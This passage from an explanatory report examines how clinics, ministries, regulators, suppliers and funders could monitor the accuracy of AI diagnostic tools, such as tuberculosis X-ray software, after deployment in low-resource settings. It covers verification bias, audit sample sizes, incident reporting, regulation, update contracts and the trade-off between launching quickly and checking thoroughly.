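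Some programmes test a few of the people their software cleared, perhaps because a doctor was worried about them. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) uses an invented example to show how misleading the results can be. A scan for cancer is abnormal in 100 of 500 people. Biopsies of 75 of those 100 find cancer in 50. Biopsies of 40 of the 400 people with normal scans find cancer in five.

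Among people who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But only one in ten people with normal scans had a biopsy, so the five cancers found among them represent about 50. Three-quarters of people with abnormal scans had a biopsy, so the 50 cancers found among them represent about 67. The scan therefore caught about 67 of 117 cancers, a sensitivity of 57%.

The correction works only if the 40 people were typical of everyone with a normal scan. If doctors chose them because they looked ill, the true number of missed cancers would be lower than 50. The result also depends heavily on a handful of people:

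| Cancers found among the 40 | Corrected sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 5 | 57% |
| 3 | 69% |
| 2 | 77% |
| 1 | 87% |
| 0 | 100% |

Cronin and Vickers found the same fragility in published research. A study of a self-collected HPV swab in 435 women reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. Only 122 of the women had the reference examination, and it found no cases the swab had missed. One missed case would have lowered the corrected sensitivity to 70%.

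Even the Kano study had partial verification. The researchers counted patients without symptoms as free of the three conditions, and only 327 of the 449 adults in the anaemia analysis had a test. Neither the model nor the health worker decided who was tested, so this is less serious than testing only the people a tool has flagged, but it may still have hidden some mild cases.

### How large would a proper check have to be?

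To avoid these problems, a programme could give everyone the reference test for a while. The number of people it needs depends on how precisely it wants to know the sensitivity. *A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity* gives the standard formula:

confirmed cases needed = 1.96² × S × (1 − S) / L²

S is the expected sensitivity, L is the acceptable margin of error on either side, and 1.96 is the value for 95% confidence. For a sensitivity of 80% and a margin of 5 points, this gives 3.84 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.0025, or about 246 cases. If 1% of people have the disease, the programme must test about 24,600 people to find that many cases.

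| Expected sensitivity | Margin | Cases needed | People to test at 1% prevalence | People to test at 5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 points | 246 | 24,600 | 4,920 |
| 90% | 5 points | 138 | 13,800 | 2,760 |
| 80% | 10 points | 61 | 6,100 | 1,220 |

The hypothetical rural clinic has ten tuberculosis cases a month, so it would need to test everyone for just over two years to reach 246 cases. Because the original detector was replaced after eighteen months, the estimate would mix results from two machines.

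Testing everyone is also expensive. *Clinical evaluation of computer-aided digital x-ray detection of pulmonary tuberculosis* (Scott, Perumal and colleagues, 2025) estimated the costs of community screening in South Africa. Giving everyone a laboratory test cost $4,698 for each person diagnosed and started on treatment. Testing only those flagged by CAD4TB cost $2,207 to $3,745, depending on the threshold, but found fewer cases. A programme that tested everyone to audit its software would lose that saving during the audit.

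Large research projects also have difficulty counting the cases that screening misses. Scott and colleagues drew on five studies that had screened 52,474 people, but only 10,886 had both a usable X-ray and a sputum result. The analysis left out the 31,704 people who screened negative at the start. Any tuberculosis among them was probably hard to see on an X-ray, so the software's sensitivity in the whole community may be lower than the published figure.

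A cheaper option is to check a random sample of the people the software cleared. WHO's *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters* describes having a human reader reread every X-ray the software marked abnormal and, for example, 10% of those it marked normal. In the programme that screens 10,000 people, the reader would reread almost 900 X-rays marked normal. A perfect reader would find about one missed case among them if the software's sensitivity was 90%, and about three if it was 70%. These numbers are so small that even after the decline to 70%, a perfect reader would find one or none about a fifth of the time, and real readers would also miss some cases.

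Such a sample, like the regrading at Aravind, is slow to reveal a moderate decline. Programmes can improve their chances of detecting one by combining results from several rounds, but the software continues to miss patients in the meantime.

### Complaints and incident reports

Health workers, patients and manufacturers can report problems to a regulator without anyone planning a study. The United States keeps such reports about medical devices in a large public database called MAUDE. The system can pick up visible harm. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* describes a navigation device for sinus surgery that had been on sale for about three years when its maker added AI in 2021. Regulators had received eight reports of malfunctions or injuries before the change, and received at least 100 after it.

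The reports are unconfirmed and don't establish that the AI caused the problems. Reports may have increased because surgeons used the device more often or became more alert to problems with it. But the increase gave investigators a reason to look, which is the purpose of the reporting system.

A missed case of tuberculosis is much less likely to produce a report. The patient has to return to a clinic, and someone has to diagnose the disease, find the earlier X-ray, suspect the software and file a report. If each step happened half the time, the 30 missed cases in the example above would lead to about one report. A regulator who received one report from 10,000 screenings would probably conclude that the software was very safe.

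Late reports add to the problem even in a rich country. *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data* (Schneider, 2025) describes an analysis of reports to MAUDE from September 2019 to December 2022. More than a million, or nearly 30%, were late or had missing or invalid dates. According to BMJ Group, which published the analysis, among reports with usable dates, 22.4% of those about high-risk devices were late, compared with 6.9% for low-risk devices. Without reliable dates, an investigator can't easily tell whether problems began before or after a software update.

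Public complaints work best for catching errors that people can see, such as wrong insurance premiums in Kenya. A lack of complaints is very weak evidence that software isn't wrongly clearing patients, because those patients can't easily see the error.

### What each check can still do

Staff surveys are a good way to find workflow mismatches. In Kano, 44% of health workers said the advice was too long, and 44% said it was too vague. A developer could act on these complaints without knowing whether any diagnosis was right. Staff seem to answer more frankly when asked at the end of a placement than on a form after every visit, especially if reporting a fault on the form means extra work.

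Chart review can catch errors that are visible in the written record, such as a wrong dose, a dangerous combination of drugs or advice that contradicts local guidelines. It is also quick enough to use on hundreds of visits. Reviewers' judgments about whether patients are better off deserve less trust, unless someone who has examined a sample of the same patients reaches a similar conclusion.

Clinicians are most useful as a check when they have information the software lacks. The wildlife patrollers in India could reject a bad prediction because they knew the forest, and a midwife may know that a cervix looked healthy before blood covered the lens. If clinicians are asked to record their own opinion before they see the software's output, as in Kano and the SAKHI study, the programme can also count how often they change their minds.

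Counts of referrals and cases can still give early warning of a large change. Incident reports are suited to dramatic harm that is too rare to appear in any sample.

A clinic may also get some independent evidence from tests it would do anyway. Suppose two of the ten people with tuberculosis who come to the rural clinic each month are coughing up blood, and the nurse sends everyone with that symptom for a sputum test, whatever the software's score. After six months, the laboratory will have confirmed about 12 cases, and the nurse can look up how many of them the software had cleared. A sound detector would have cleared about one, and the failing detector about five. A result as bad as the second would be a strong reason to stop relying on the software. A good result would not prove that it still catches early cases, because people who are coughing up blood tend to have more visible disease,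 and the software may do better on them.

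## Who is responsible for monitoring once the pilot ends?

Suppose the nurse in the rural clinic looks up her 12 confirmed patients and finds that the software had cleared five of them. She can stop trusting it, but she may not be able to change its threshold or find out whether the new detector caused the errors. During a pilot, she could have phoned the research team, but now nobody at the district office is responsible for dealing with faults.

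The SAKHI cervical screening project had that kind of support. Koot and colleagues describe quarterly project meetings, a physician in each country who advised midwives on difficult cases, and a four-person support team in India with a hotline. Grants from the European Union and the Indian government paid for the work, and ethics committees in all three countries approved it. When a pilot becomes a routine service, such arrangements lapse unless another organisation takes them over. WHO (2026) has issued recommendations for overseeing health research that involves AI, but this oversight usually ends with the study.

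### What each organisation can do

Five kinds of organisation could take over the monitoring, and each has different information and powers:

| | What it can see | What it can pay for | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | The model, its training data and every update | Tests, out of its income from sales | The software |
| Clinic network | Patients, staff and the state of the machines | Training and small audits | The threshold and how staff work |
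| Health ministry | Laboratory and treatment records from many clinics | Larger studies, if its budget allows | Which product public clinics use |
| Regulator | Whatever suppliers and clinics report | Inspections | Whether a product stays on sale |
| Funder | The reports it asks for | Almost any check, until the grant ends | The conditions of the grant |

The evidence of a missed tuberculosis case is usually split between several organisations. A ministry laboratory may diagnose the patient months later, while the AI score that wrongly marked her as negative is stored on a computer in the clinic or on the supplier's server. Someone has to match the two records, and the supplier has little commercial reason to do this. Penda Health could improve AI Consult quickly because it ran the clinics, phoned the patients and controlled the tool, a combination that few public clinics have.

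The law often doesn't settle who should look for errors either. Latest Health News' *Artificial intelligence and liability in health systems across the WHO European region* (2026) summarises a WHO policy brief warning that unclear duties for manufacturers, health workers and organisations may leave gaps in accountability. Patients may also find it hard to prove that anyone was at fault. *From pilot to policy* (2026), an opinion article, argues that many developing countries have not decided how developers, clinicians and hospitals should share liability for AI. Organisations have less reason to look for missed cases if they don't expect to pay for them.

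### What WHO expects of programmes and manufacturers

WHO assigns much of the work on tuberculosis software to the programme that uses it. In its 2021 toolkit, WHO calls local calibration of the threshold essential for each product, setting and population. One country might therefore need separate studies for a city hospital, a health centre that screens miners and a rural community.

In the toolkit's most reliable design, everyone gives a sputum sample, whatever the software's score. A cheaper design selects people whose tuberculosis status is already known. If 2% of people have tuberculosis and the expected sensitivity is 80%, the cheaper design needs 492 people instead of 12,300. But if the cases come from a tuberculosis clinic's files, the software may perform better in the study than it will in village screening.

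WHO also assesses the products themselves. EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025) reproduces WHO's announcement that six products had met its standards for people aged 15 and over. The Foundation for Innovative New Diagnostics (FIND), a non-profit in Geneva, had first tested them on an independent platform. A ministry can use the list to rule out weak products, but it still has to find a threshold for its own clinics.

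A draft specification by WHO (2024) describes what manufacturers would submit for prequalification, a separate assessment of a product's quality. They would list every software version mentioned in their evidence, with what changed, why, and what tests were done. If they relied on a study of an older version, they would have to justify why the results still applied. WHO would audit products after listing them and remove any that no longer met the specification.

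The draft assumes that trained radiographers take the X-rays, whereas the invented clinic has a nurse with two days' training. The draft also leaves health ministries and programme managers to study whether the software improves care. This makes some sense, because a manufacturer can't control what happens after a referral, but it leaves ministries with small budgets to run some of the most expensive studies.

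WHO's guidance on large multimodal models, the class that includes the models behind AI Consult, recommends a larger role for governments. According to UN Innovation Network's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence for Health*, governments should assign a regulator to approve such tools for health care, as far as resources allow. After a large-scale release, independent auditors should assess the effects and publish their findings. This advice is voluntary, and a government that can't afford a regulator may not be able to afford auditors either.

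### National rules in Bangladesh, Uganda and India

Koot and colleagues found no official policy on AI in health care in Bangladesh or Uganda. Both countries require a government agency's permission for medical devices, but SAKHI was not registered in either, so the project used it only for research. Its developers could update the software from India whenever staff connected the phone to a computer, and they did this to improve data exchange with the project's medical records. In routine use, the developers could deliver a new model the same way, and without a policy it is unclear who would have to check the model.

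India has much more detailed rules. Its device regulator, the Central Drugs Standard Control Organisation (CDSCO), published the final version of its *Guidance document on Medical Device Software under MDR 2017* (2026) in July. The document covers duties after a product goes on sale and introduces the Algorithm Change Protocol. Conventus Law defines the protocol as a documented plan for managing expected changes to an algorithm without compromising its safety, performance or intended use.

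An earlier draft shows how this might work. Companies would notify CDSCO of minor fixes and get approval before major changes, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. They could make changes covered by an approved protocol without applying for another licence. India Briefing's *CDSCO Moves to Regulate Medical Device Software in India* adds that manufacturers would keep performance records and submit periodic safety reports.

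The draft defined a minor change as one that doesn't affect intended use, safety or performance. A supplier that looked only at the AUROC could honestly describe an update as minor even if, like some CAD4TB updates, it shifted the scores enough to make an old threshold unsafe. A regulator could catch such updates by asking how many patients each version flags at the threshold clinics already use.

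The guidance also has limited force. BioSpectrum India's *CDSCO releases guidance document on medical device software* says that it reflects current practice under India's 2017 device rules and is not a new control. India has 671 centres that voluntarily report harm from medical devices after launch, according to IMDRF (2026), an international forum of device regulators. Like the American incident-report database, these centres are unlikely to receive reports of patients whom software wrongly cleared.

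Richer countries have gaps too. Stanciuc (2026), in *WHO warns Europe’s AI health governance gap is becoming irreversible*, reports that nearly two-thirds of countries in WHO's European Region use AI for diagnosis, while one in 12 has a strategy to govern it. The other countries may still regulate AI through ordinary device law.

### What a buyer needs to know about an update

A clinic that receives a new version of the software needs to know whether its old threshold still works. The supplier may not tell the clinic what changed, or which patients and machines the training images came from. Qin and colleagues point out that software, unlike traditional diagnostic tests, is updated frequently and so needs constant evaluation.

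A buyer that keeps its own test set can check how an update changes the system's results without learning any trade secrets. Suppose a ministry stores 500 X-rays from its clinics with laboratory results, including 100 from people with tuberculosis. The old version catches 90 of the 100 at a threshold of 60. If the new version catches only 70 at 60 but 90 at 45, the ministry can check how many healthy people the lower threshold would flag, then make the change before any clinic installs the update.

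The ministry should not give these images to the supplier for training, because a model may do unusually well on images it was trained on. The test also works only for software changes. It would not reveal a worn detector, since the stored X-rays all came from working machines.

A purchase contract could secure the information and the time for such a test. Each of these terms has some precedent:

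| Contract term | What it allows the buyer to do | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of each update, with a list of changes | Test the threshold before switching | WHO's draft asks manufacturers for a history of versions |
| New versions at no extra cost | Keep the product supported | Stop TB Partnership's catalogue includes updates in its support packages |
| Access to a log of every result | Match scores with later diagnoses | SAKHI saved a file with the midwife's finding and its own |
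| Tests on local images | Compare the old and new versions | Researchers in Lesotho used survey data to set a threshold |
| The right to return to the old version | Undo a harmful update | Fehr and colleagues ran three versions of CAD4TB on the same images |

These precedents come from different projects, and none is a contract that combines all five terms. The Lesotho study, *Computer-aided detection thresholds for digital chest radiography interpretation in tuberculosis diagnostic algorithms* (2024), shows how a ministry might assemble a test set from a national survey it has already paid for. But the survey lacked laboratory results for most participants, so the researchers tried six ways of handling the gaps.

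Stop TB Partnership's *Screening and Triage for TB using Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) Technology* gives the most practical purchasing advice. The Partnership is a United Nations-hosted organisation that also supplies CAD products. Its guide advises buyers to make sure new versions cost nothing extra, and warns that each update requires fresh data and possibly a new threshold. It also describes several ways to choose a threshold, from a full research study to "set and forget".

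Paying for updates can become a problem when a grant ends. In the guide's price list, from about 2021, a permanent CAD4TB licence with its computer cost $15,500, and an extra three years of support and maintenance cost $11,475. The corresponding prices for another product, InferRead DR Chest, were $4,782 and $522. If a grant covered only the licence, a clinic using CAD4TB could be left with a bill almost three-quarters as large as the original price. If the clinic didn't pay, it might keep an old version whose threshold still worked, but it would have no help when the software broke down.

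Some of these terms are harder to get for language models. A clinic can't return to a hosted model after the supplier has shut it down, so it needs a guaranteed period in which the old and new versions both run. OpenAI's short notice for GPT-4o suggests that a clinic should put this guarantee in a contract.

### What the large programmes have promised

Google reports in *How AI is making eyesight-saving care more accessible in resource-constrained settings* that it is licensing its eye-screening model to Forus Health, AuroLab and Perceptra for use in India and Thailand. The three partners aim to deliver six million free screenings over ten years and are responsible for seeking local regulatory approval. Google has also worked with the Thai health ministry on cost-effectiveness and on how to introduce the model in public hospitals.

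The announcement sets a target of six million screenings in ten years but describes no plan for checking accuracy after launch. Google has done such checks before, by having specialists regrade images from Aravind Eye Hospital and elsewhere. The target averages 600,000 screenings a year. If specialists kept regrading about 1,600 images a year, they would check roughly one screening in 375, even if each image came from a different patient. That might be enough to detect a large fall in accuracy across the whole service, but not a faulty camera in one town.

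Licensing also spreads the information across more organizations. Google knows how it trained the model, a partner may supply the camera and deal with the regulator, and a hospital learns which patients later lose their sight. A useful monitoring agreement would have to name who will combine this information.

The Gates Foundation and OpenAI are supporting Horizon1000, a programme that aims to equip 1,000 primary care clinics in sub-Saharan Africa with AI tools by 2028, starting in Rwanda (Fortune, 2026). Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria will follow, according to EMPHNET's *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions*. GeekWire reports that the tools will help with patient intake, triage, referrals and follow-up, and are meant to support health workers rather than replace them.

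The publicised target, like Google's, measures reach. The two organisations have committed up to $50 million in money, technology and technical support, or at most $50,000 per clinic. Expert review of the advice need not use much of that. If physicians reviewed 100 visits per clinic each year and spent ten minutes on each, as the Kenyan reviewers did on each record, 1,000 clinics would need about 16,700 hours of review a year, or roughly nine full-time physicians. In countries where doctors are scarce, finding nine physicians to read notes may be harder than paying them.

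Independent monitoring matters here because OpenAI is both a funder and a possible supplier, and Penda's own team had rated AI Consult more favourably than outside physicians later did. In *Equity by design in artificial intelligence for primary care*, Brey, Gitau and colleagues (2026), two of whom are Gates Foundation employees, propose five tests and argue that failing any one should slow an AI system's expansion. They want evidence from routine conditions, with safety results broken down by place, language and gender. They also call for records that let people review and correct the AI's decisions, and for staff whose job includes watching for errors and drift. Their article is a journal comment and does not commit Horizon1000 to anything, but the programme's partners could adopt its tests as conditions for adding clinics.

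### Does strict monitoring cost lives?

Bill Gates argued for moving quickly when he announced Horizon1000. He wrote, in a post quoted by LexisNexis, that in poorer countries with severe shortages of health workers, AI "can be a gamechanger in expanding access to quality care". If patients would otherwise see nobody, spending a year on tests leaves them without help for that year, and an imperfect tool can still be better than nothing.

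But the alternative is often poor care rather than no care. Brey and colleagues cite an estimate that 8.6 million deaths a year in 137 low- and middle-income countries are associated with inadequate access to good care, and most of these people did seek treatment. A tool that gives bad advice could make such care worse, and nobody would know without monitoring.

Whether to delay the launch and whether to monitor the software afterward are separate choices. Suppose ten people with tuberculosis come to the invented clinic each month. Staff find five of them without the software and nine with it. Eighteen months after the earliest possible launch, a failing detector reduces the nine to six. Regular checks would lead to a repair within three months.

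| | Cases found in three years, out of 360 |
|---|---|
| No software | 180 |
| Launch at once, without checks | 270 |
| Launch at once, with checks | 315 |
| Wait six months, then launch with checks | 291 |
| Wait a year, then launch with checks | 267 |

Waiting six months to set up the checks is better than never checking, but waiting a year is slightly worse. A full WHO calibration study in a clinic this small would take about two years, so requiring one before launch would do more harm than good. The Manila team in *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* instead chose its starting threshold using stored X-rays and adjusted it after launch. A ministry could do something similar and collect better evidence while the clinic uses the software.

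The example favours speed because it assumes that the software helps. In Kano and at Penda, researchers could not establish that language-model advice improved patients' health. Delaying a tool that doesn't help does patients no harm, and launching it may use up money and staff time. The comparison also changes if staff could already find seven cases a month by themselves, because a clinic that relied on the failing software would then do worse than one without it.

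Checks also compete for money with new clinics. In the example, software adds 135 cases per clinic with checks and 90 without them, so a funder would find more cases by paying for checks as long as they cost less than a third of the budget. But that assumes every clinic's detector fails. If only one in ten did, the checks would be worth at most about 3% of the budget. Nobody has measured how often deployed systems fail in this way, so a funder can't yet calculate the right share. Horizon1000 could help measure this rate by checking its first clinics in Rwanda more thoroughly than it could afford to check all 1,000.
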